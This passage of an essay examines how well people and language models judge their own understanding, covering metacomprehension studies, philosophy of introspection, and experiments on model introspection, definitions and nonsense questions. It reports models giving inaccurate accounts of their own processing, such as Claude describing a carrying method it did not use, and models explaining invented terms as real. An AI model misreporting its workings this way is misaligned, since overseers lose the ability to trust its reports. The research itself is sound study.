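The gap also appears with more abstract subjects. In the international survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* (2020), more than 70% of people said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick out the definition and explanation most widely accepted by scientists from three options for each. The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition, where more than 70% said they could explain it and at least 63% chose correctly. However, the questions tested whether people knew what scientists accept, and a person could get that wrong and still have a reasonable idea of what climate change is.

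How much this matters to Descartes depends on whether understanding a zip is like understanding an idea. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended a modern form of transparency for understanding in general, claiming that nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies with a counterexample. You find that your refrigerator is warm, notice that it is unplugged, and think you understand why it stopped. But perhaps a short circuit stopped it, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. You then don't understand why it stopped, and you couldn't have discovered this by introspection. Grimm adds that astrologers may have the same conscious experience of seeing how things fit together as scientists.

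Zagzebski could answer that you do understand something, which is that refrigerators need electricity. Grimm thinks this too is a claim about how the world works, and that we have no special inner access to whether such claims are true. But he allows that our understanding of *concepts* may be transparent in the way she describes.

This exception is important because Descartes' examples were triangles and chiliagons. People who cannot explain how a zip works still know what a zip is. They can recognise one, say what it is for, and understand the question they failed to answer. They overestimate how much they know about its mechanism, but a defender of introspection can say that they never lacked the idea. The exception doesn't apply to every concept, though. Someone who thinks they know what "inflation" or "supervenience" means may find, when they try to explain it, that they can only use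 the word in familiar sentences.

### Predicting a test score

Research on *metacomprehension*, a person's judgement of how well they have understood something, comes closer to measuring how good people's judgements are. Participants read several texts, rate how well they understood each one or predict their score on it, and then take a test on all of them. Researchers want to know whether each reader can tell the texts they understood better from the ones they understood worse. Overconfidence, such as predicting five out of five for every text and scoring three each time, is a separate matter.

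Researchers often measure this ability with a statistic called gamma. They take every pair of texts for which both the reader's ratings and the test scores differ. If the ratings put *C* of these pairs in the right order and *D* in the wrong order, then

gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

A reader who orders every pair correctly has a gamma of 1, and guessing gives about 0. A gamma of 0.24 means the reader orders 62 pairs out of 100 correctly and 38 incorrectly.

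In the largest analysis, *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020) combined the results of 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026) reports similar typical gammas of about 0.25 to 0.27.

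People are reliably better than chance at judging their own understanding, but not by much. A student with time to revise only one of two chapters would choose the one they understood less well a little more than six times in ten.

The figure may understate how well people judge their own understanding. Tests in these studies are often short, so a reader who answers three of five questions correctly on one text and four on another may have been luckier the second time, which no one could predict. The review article *Metacomprehension* (2007) argues that the usual method may itself lower accuracy, and reports that people can judge their comprehension very accurately under a different one.

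People also judge their understanding much better if they wait a while after reading and then list keywords that capture the point of each text. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* reports that adults' gamma rose from 0.27 when they simply rated their comprehension to about 0.70 with this exercise, which means ordering about 85 pairs of texts out of 100 correctly. Sixth-graders reached about 0.40 with the same exercise, while children in other studies who had no such help did no better than chance.

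The delay seems to help because people soon forget a text's exact wording but remember its gist for longer. Right after reading, they can produce keywords by repeating the author's phrases, but later they have to rely on what they understood.

Keith Thiede and colleagues (2005) found that people judged their understanding of a text much better if they waited after reading it and then produced keywords for it themselves. Waiting alone, or waiting and then thinking about the text, did not improve their judgements. This counts against the view that people can tell how well they grasp an idea just by attending to it. The readers who produced keywords still judged their understanding privately, like the man in Wittgenstein's example who silently works out the next number before saying that he can go on, but they relied on what they had learned from the attempt.

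Drawing can help in the same way. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, asked students to read six extracts from a geology textbook and predict how many of five questions on each they would get right. The questions required some reasoning. For example, the text on El Niño never mentioned anchovies, but one question asked when they would do best off Peru, which students had to work out from what they had read about sea temperatures and currents.

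The 188 students were particularly bad at telling which topics they had understood when only some of the extracts had illustrations. Students who made sketches while reading judged their understanding more accurately. Wiley and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which fifth-graders judged their understanding better when they drew the causes and effects in a text, but not when they drew the objects it mentioned. Picturing something may not help people judge whether they understand it, just as Descartes thought that picturing a chiliagon doesn't help a person understand it.

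### Ease and familiarity

Most psychologists explain these results by saying that people infer their own understanding from signs, usually without realising it, rather than observe it. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) compares this inference with memory. There is growing evidence that the feeling of remembering is often a conclusion people have drawn, though they take it as direct contact with something stored in the mind. The report warns that a false feeling of comprehension can be as compelling a reason to act as real comprehension.

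One such sign is how easily a text reads, which psychologists call *fluency*. It is a sensible sign to use, since texts that people don't understand are usually harder to read. But a writer can make a text easier to read without making it easier to understand, and a quick look at a diagram can make a process seem simple. Wiley and colleagues caution that studies have not consistently found that adding pictures to a text increases readers' confidence. Different pictures seem to mislead people in different ways.

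Another sign people go by is familiarity with the subject. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), Glenberg and Epstein asked students of physics and music theory to read 16 texts from both fields and rate their confidence that they could draw inferences from them. The students predicted quite accurately which field they would do better in. But within a field, those with more training were worse at telling which texts they had understood. Glenberg and Epstein's explanation is that a physics student thinks "I know physics" and rates the text accordingly, without assessing what they got from it.

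Jee, Wiley and Griffin re-examined this result in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (2006). They report that researchers had cited it for almost twenty years as evidence that experts judge their understanding less accurately than novices. Even if experts are no worse, the result shows how someone could accurately report how well they understood a text without introspecting on that understanding. A friend who knew which course the student was taking could have made much the same prediction.

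Repetition may add to the problem. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) examined 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. This is only indirect evidence, because judging that a statement is true is different from judging that one understands it. But if repetition can make a statement seem truer, hearing "the fastest motion" for years could plausibly make the phrase seem better understood.

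People may also mistake what they could look up for what they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get. Leibniz's geometer trusted that he could supply the meaning of "side" himself, but someone who trusts that a search would supply it may feel just as well informed. That person could be right that a search would find the answer and still know nothing about the subject.

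Even if people infer their understanding from such signs, there may still be an experience of grasping an idea, of the kind Bourget and Pitt describe, and people may rely on easier signs instead. But a defender of that experience has to explain why people make so little use of it when they are asked whether they understand and have every reason to answer correctly.

### Whether to trust the feeling

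Drawing on research of this kind, the philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding an explanation often comes from two well-known biases. People are generally overconfident, and once they know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it. An explanation can therefore feel right even when it is wrong. As Grimm reports Trout's view, understanding is merely a "subjective feeling", not a form of knowledge or anything else of value to an inquirer. On this view, scientists should ask whether an explanation is accurate and ignore whether it satisfies them.

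Petri Ylikoski takes a more moderate position in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009). He reserves the word "understanding" for something more than a feeling, and argues that the feeling of understanding and actual understanding often occur without each other, probably in science as well as in everyday life.

Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, gives such feelings a more useful role in the step from one thought to the next. In an example from Paul Boghossian, whenever an anxious man thinks "I'm having so much fun", he finds himself thinking "but there's so much suffering in the world". The second thought comes because of what the first was about, but it doesn't seem to him to *follow*. In ordinary reasoning the conclusion does seem to follow, and Shea proposes that this is because a feeling of reliability accompanies the step.

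Suppose a card is red at the bottom if it is green at the top. If you learn that the top is green, you conclude at once that the bottom is red. Now suppose another card is yellow at the bottom if it is blue at the top, and you learn that the bottom is not yellow. It follows just as certainly that the top is not blue, but most people find this step less smooth and feel less sure of it. On Shea's account, feeling less sure prompts them to slow down and check.

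The feeling is useful because experience adjusts it. If a way of reasoning leads to contradictions, failed plans or puzzled looks from other people, it gradually feels less reliable. Logic students, for example, often begin by reasoning "If it's raining, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it's raining". After enough exercises and corrections, many stop finding this natural. Shea reviews research on how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy in other tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. He expects feelings about inference to track reliability "not very well, but well enough to be useful".

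Nobody has measured the feeling he describes. The experiments on reasoning asked people how confident they were in their *conclusions*, which also depends on things like how plausible the conclusion is and how quickly it came to mind. In one standard problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People for whom the wrong answer comes most easily are also the least likely to check it.

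Trout and Shea disagree more about how to use the facts than about the facts themselves. A correlation of 0.24 is far too weak for a scientist to use in judging whether an explanation is true, which was Trout's concern, but it may be strong enough to help a reader choose which page to reread. The feeling of understanding should also be more trustworthy in some areas than in others. People who do arithmetic every day quickly find out when they are wrong, so they have had many chances to adjust their confidence, whereas someone who talks about "the fastest motion" may never discover a mistake.

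Even if Shea is right, his view gives little support to the claim that people can feel themselves grasp a particular idea. He says the feeling is the same for every step of reasoning that seems reliable, and that a person can have it without understanding the concepts involved. Pitt had objected to such an all-purpose feeling because people could not use it to identify which thought they were having.

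Shea's examples also show that the warning can come late. Someone who started reasoning with "tonk" would soon run into contradictions, so the word would never come to feel reliable. But the assumption that there is a set for every condition, which made Frege's system inconsistent, seems harmless to most people who encounter it. Philosophy students become wary of it after somebody shows them Russell's paradox.

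## Whether language models can report their own internal states

People usually judge how well they understand a text by signs such as how easy it was to read. A language model can also write "I understand", but it learned to write from text in which people often say this. Its statement is introspective evidence only if it depends on the internal state it describes. If the model would have written the same words whatever was happening inside it, they are not evidence of that state.

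Researchers can test introspective reports more directly in a language model than in a person. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts these numbers, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the final layer's list for the most recent token to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers it computes in its layers are called *activations*. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, has 64 layers and computes 5,120 numbers per token at each of them. Researchers can record these numbers, or change some of them while the model is running and see whether its answers change.

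### An accurate answer is not enough

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of activations gave the rough size of the sum, while another gave its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had learned this description from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

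The model described a correct way to add that was different from the one it had used. People do this too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's report of its internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state. This dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate activations that make a model likely to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. The model may naturally begin with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then leads it to add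 "love". The answer is accurate and depends on the activations, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. One is *privileged access*, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the model's input alone. A model's report of its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its next token, can fail this condition. In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan found that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But other researchers then showed that the model was relying on the sentence's style, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) recounts. If they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting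 was, and a different model reading the same text judged the temperature just as well.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when they had models predict labels calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input matched or beat the models. When the labels had nothing to do with the input's meaning, one model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always guessing the most common label.

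Their other condition is *second-order computation*, which means that the report must come from a representation of the model's other representations. A model uses its activations to label a film review "positive", but nobody would call this introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. The rule could be very accurate, and an outsider who saw only the text could not match its accuracy, but it would not represent the activations as the model's own states.

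This second condition is stricter than some philosophers' idea of introspection, in which people learn what they believe by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could more easily meet that standard. For someone deciding whether to trust a report, privileged access also matters more than whether the model represents its own states. A smoke alarm, for example, is good evidence of smoke even though it has no representation of its own states.

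### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, the model was asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers first trained the model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new tasks. If the first model had only the examples to rely on, the second should have done as well.

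Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o likewise scored 49.4% on itself, while Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour raised its score only to about 35%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, but this training included no questions about how it would now behave. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%).

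Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would write and then picks out the second letter, much like B's silent calculation in Wittgenstein's example. This process would give the model privileged access, since another model that went through the same steps would arrive at its own answer rather than the first model's. But the model would be exercising an ability rather than observing it, and Singh and colleagues point out that the process would not require second-order computation.

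The suggestion also fits the failures. The models could not predict the length of their answers, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. A model probably cannot run through a whole story internally before producing its first word. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?". It predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

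In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) looked for a similar advantage in models that had not been specially trained to predict themselves. A model's probabilities show whether it is more likely to produce "The keys are on the table" or "The keys is on the table". The researchers compared these probabilities with the model's answers to the question of which sentence was better English. They tested 21 open models on about 1,000 such pairs. If a model's answers reflected its own probabilities, the answers should have matched those probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's, such as one that had the same training from a different random starting point.

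The models' answers about grammar did not predict their own probabilities better than they predicted those of similar models. The models did well on grammar whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities, but even within one model the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues also found no advantage when they asked the models which of two words better continued a text, including nonsense texts that had no right answer.

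They suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found an advantage because of the special training, or because the models they compared were too different. Their own result is compatible with the models being right about English. A linguist who looks up a rule may judge a sentence correctly without reporting how it sounds to her. Similarly, the models may have answered from what they had learned about grammar, just as Claude described addition from what it had learned about arithmetic.

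### Planting a concept

Lindsey's method, *concept injection*, gives researchers more control over the state the model has to report. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations.

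Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have found out by reading its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

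Most trials failed. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injected thought even though the injection had plainly influenced its wording: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, so newer models may do even better, but among the others, more capable models did not consistently do better.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model meant what it said. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The result also means that researchers can plant evidence of an intention the model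 never had.

### Noticing that something is odd

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that a model can detect an injection without correctly naming the concept. They tested two large open models on 821 concepts. Depending on the layer used, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named at most 13.9% of the concepts. When it named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word, so "apple" is probably a default answer.

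They conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*: the model detects that something is unusual, but not what it is. When it does name the concept correctly, this may be because the injection makes it more likely to produce the word. In one test, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. It still detected almost as many injections, but it mentioned the concept much less often when they had injected it in later layers. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answers than wrong ones, perhaps because the injection took time to overcome the default.

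Injections also made Qwen give some false reports. At many layers, it said "yes" just as often when the researchers asked whether another model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at a layer where this happened less, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. At layers like this one, it still reported injected thoughts more often than false experiences like having hands, so Lederman and Mahowald think it detects something.

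*Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026), a study of models that can also process images, found a similar gap. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts. It produced the right word more often, 8.7% of the time, when it received the injection without being asked about its thoughts. Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, named the concept correctly more often when asked about its thoughts than the injection alone would explain. Detection may therefore be content-agnostic in some models but not in others.

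Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a group that includes Lindsey, traced how Gemma detects an injection:

1. By default, components that the researchers call gates push the model towards answering "No".
2. An injection activates many other components in earlier layers, each sensitive to particular kinds of disturbance.
3. These components suppress the gates.
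4. If they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

The default answer also depends on training. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model became able to tell the two cases apart during training on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Removing Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from none to 7.3%. When a model reports noticing nothing, it may therefore be repeating a denial it learned in training. Such a denial is weak evidence that nothing was injected,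 just as the default confidence of the readers Glenberg and colleagues studied was weak evidence that they had understood the text.

Singh and colleagues questioned what the models were detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by noticing only that something was unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama did little better than guessing, and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

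This doesn't prove that the models cannot introspect. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might represent a state without representing where it came from, just as someone with a tune in their head may not know whether they heard it on the radio that morning. Lindsey found some evidence that models can separate an injected concept from the text they are given. Claude models could copy out a sentence while naming an unrelated concept that he had injected as they processed it. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat their test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

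Locating an injection, however, may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered the activations for one of them, and asked which it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time, when guessing would give 11.1%. But a simple classifier trained on the activations was right 99.1% of the time, and a similar classifier scored 37.2% even on an untrained version of the network with random weights. The injection leaves such an obvious trace that a model could find it without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered a slightly later layer instead.

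*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) takes a more favourable view. It also kept the visible text fixed while changing the activations, and varied the position of the injection to see whether the model's reports followed it. It concludes that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it before answering. Even if this is right, that internal state is a disturbance the researchers created.

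Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their activations as well as report them. They asked four models to output the same sentence 50 times and gave a score after each attempt. The score depended on the activations, for example on how strongly they indicated positive sentiment, but the researchers didn't tell the models this. The models showed no reliable control. In one set of tests, the positive signal rose whether the scores rewarded it, penalised it or were random. This is only weak evidence about introspection, because people can report many states they can't control, such as hunger.

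### Reporting what training has taught

Ordinary models don't have patterns planted in them while they work, so it would be more useful to know whether they can report states they acquired through training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, was choosing a washing machine. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to features such as noise and price. The model saw which machine Samsa preferred in each pair but never saw the weights, and it couldn't work them out from common sense. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

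Early in training, the model already chose well. The weights that the researchers inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the secret weights, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the inferred ones. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to describe its preferences. The early stage fits Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never described their preferences accurately.

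Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 models that described their preferences accurately with 32 that did not. Both groups chose well. They measured which parts of each model contributed to its choices and which to its descriptions. These parts overlapped more in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. This is better evidence of introspection than accuracy alone because it suggests that the descriptions and choices came from the same source, whereas the model's description in the addition example apparently came from somewhere else.

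### Having a word and grasping an idea

A model that correctly reports an injected thought about bread may still not understand what bread is. Lindsey derived the pattern for "bread" from a prompt containing the word, and injecting it makes the model more likely to produce that word. The pattern might represent what bread is, or it might be little more than a tendency to say "bread", and a correct report doesn't show which. Similarly, a student can correctly report that she is thinking of the word "supervenience" without knowing what it means.

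Detecting that something is unusual is no better as a test of understanding. The phrase "the fastest motion" misleads people because nothing about it seems unusual, and a mechanism like Gemma's gates would have no obvious reason to respond to it. Lindsey mentions research on how models distinguish names they know from names they don't, which is closer to such a test, but recognising a name may show only familiarity with it.

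Atkinson and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this, though none of these studies did so. Researchers would need two versions of a model that used a new word equally fluently in familiar sentences, but only one version could apply it to new cases. They could ask each version whether it understood the word and compare its answer with its performance on new cases. Even if the two matched, the model might be judging from the wording of the question. Researchers would therefore also have to disable whatever lets the better version apply the word to new cases, without reducing its fluency, and check whether it stopped saying that it understood.

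## What a language model's claim to understand is worth

A student who says "I understand fractions" has usually worked some problems and seen that the answers were right. A language model may write the same words only because people often write them, without having checked its understanding on any problems.

The text that language models learn from also includes the long argument about whether machines can understand anything. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% said it could and 49% said it couldn't. A model trained on such researchers' writing has many examples of both answers to imitate.

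Companies then train their models in how to talk about themselves. *BullshitBench v2*, an online critique of a test for AI models, collects some of what Anthropic has published about this. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, the company asks the model to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. A 2024 document on Claude's character includes a first-person sentence about not being afraid to disagree with mistaken views. When Claude describes itself in similar words, we learn what Anthropic wanted from it, and perhaps how it tends to behave, but not whether the description draws on its internal states. Training a model to be honest doesn't solve this problem, because an honest report can still be mistaken, as when nearly all of Glenberg's readers said they understood a passage whose contradiction they had missed.

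A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker is likelier to make it when it is true than when it is false:

strength = P(says "I understand" | understands) ÷ P(says "I understand" | does not understand)

Suppose a model would say that it understands prime numbers 98% of the time if it did, and 96% of the time if it didn't. The claim is then about 1.02 times as likely if the model understands as if it doesn't, so someone who started at 50% confidence that it understands should move to 50.5%. If the company then retrains the model to say that, as a piece of software, it doesn't really understand anything, it will say so whether or not it can tell a prime number from any other, and the denial is worth as little as the claim was. Anyone who dismisses the claim because of how the model was trained has to dismiss the denial for the same reason.

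More specific statements could be worth more. If a model wrote "I don't know that word" mostly about words it later misused, that statement would be useful. Researchers can look for this by comparing what a model says with what it can do.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this sign is also reliable for language models. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, though it recognised this when they asked about the words. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress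 Catherine the Great.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from why exams work for people. A person who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner needs only a few questions to find the mistake. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and write *f*\* for the correct one. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that matches *f*\* on those questions matches *f*\* everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

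They used definitions as the keystone and asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then set tasks that used the concepts each model had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28% (guessing gives 50%) |
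| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a piece missing | 40% |

The paper gives the first figure as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this scale makes the numbers look bigger, and halves all three. Halving the first is fair, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the rates for tasks where guessing gives 50%, so the two figures of 40% should stay as they are.

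The post's better objection is that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. They assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, but students often memorise definitions. Bourget's student Sue could recite the definition of supervenience years before she could apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, having found that requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as give the definition, made only a modest difference to how well it did on further examples. The test does show that a model's definition is poor evidence of understanding, but without human results it can't show that a student's is better evidence.

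Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model for an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the concept applied to its answer. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, did so in only 1% or 2%. Reasoning seems to have made models more consistent on this test but not on another, in which they wrote new questions on topics from a standard exam, answered them, and then graded the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it. o3-mini gave the wrong grade about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

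All these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Other studies from 2026 have found similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that models were better at saying what a character in a story knows than at using this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. The gap was 21 to 72 percentage points on one set of stories, though prompting closed part of it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) had models decide where competing firms should locate. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right strategy in roughly a fifth to a third of trials, depending on the instructions, but acted on it in only 1 of 135 trials.

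Stronger models do better. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) took problems that a model could solve and added a trap to each. The weakest of nine model configurations failed 36% of the altered problems, and the strongest failed 3%. In the hardest traps, a standard approximation no longer held. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations, including the strongest, gave exactly the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted a model would give if it used the approximation anyway. Ryle would have said that these seven lacked part of the know-how, since a pupil who understands an algebraic shortcut also knows when not to use it.

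### Well-formed nonsense

Definitions test whether a model can use a concept it claims to have. Researchers have also asked models about made-up concepts. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones. For example, they made "entermolecule chemistry" by replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule". They kept only terms that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

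Six fairly small models treated a made-up term as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So the models often explained a term that they could have rejected if someone had asked whether it was real. People make a similar mistake when they say how many animals Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it was Noah's. Jung and Gonen also tested larger commercial models, which failed too, especially when the question presupposed that the term was real.

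The results ranged from 7.3% to 73.3% across the six models. But the models that most often declined to answer about invented terms also tended to decline more often about real ones, so some of the difference was caution rather than better judgement. An invented term can also be meaningful. One of them is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could reasonably take the phrase to mean skin inflammation caused by the drug.

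Invented idioms avoid that problem, because nobody can work out from its parts whether a phrase is an established saying. In *FFE-Hallu*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) made up 200 Persian idioms and proverbs and asked six models from 2025 whether they were real. GPT-4.1 did relatively well, but most of the models struggled to tell good fakes from genuine sayings. When asked for the idiom describing a person who feels superior to others, one model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. But a person might also mistake a good fake for a real saying they had never heard, so these mistakes show ignorance of Persian customs more clearly than a failure to understand.

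Questions built on meaningless combinations of terms come closer to Leibniz's worry. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, consists of 100 such questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One asks about the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a board's resolution. Arena, an organisation that compares AI models, reports how often each model clearly objected. Three AI models graded the answers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore graded their own answers too, though *BullshitBench v2* found that the Claude judge was slightly harsher on Claude models than the other two judges were. The results ranged from 2% to 91%:

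| Model | Clear objections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may object more often. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43% in 2025. Arena thinks this rapid improvement shows that companies can train models to notice nonsense.

They may instead have trained them to object. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The critique *BullshitBench v2* adds that a model fails if it spots the problem but tries to help anyway. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave it zero. A search for phrases like "not a real concept" found explicit recognition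 of this kind in about 6% of the answers marked as accepting nonsense. Even if the true figure is somewhat higher, most of the failures were probably real.

More reasoning often lowered the scores. Arena suggests that this is because companies train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use extra time to build an answer. The critique found that reasoning helped 8 of the 25 models it compared and hurt 11. It attributes part of the harm to longer answers, which made the objection easier to miss.

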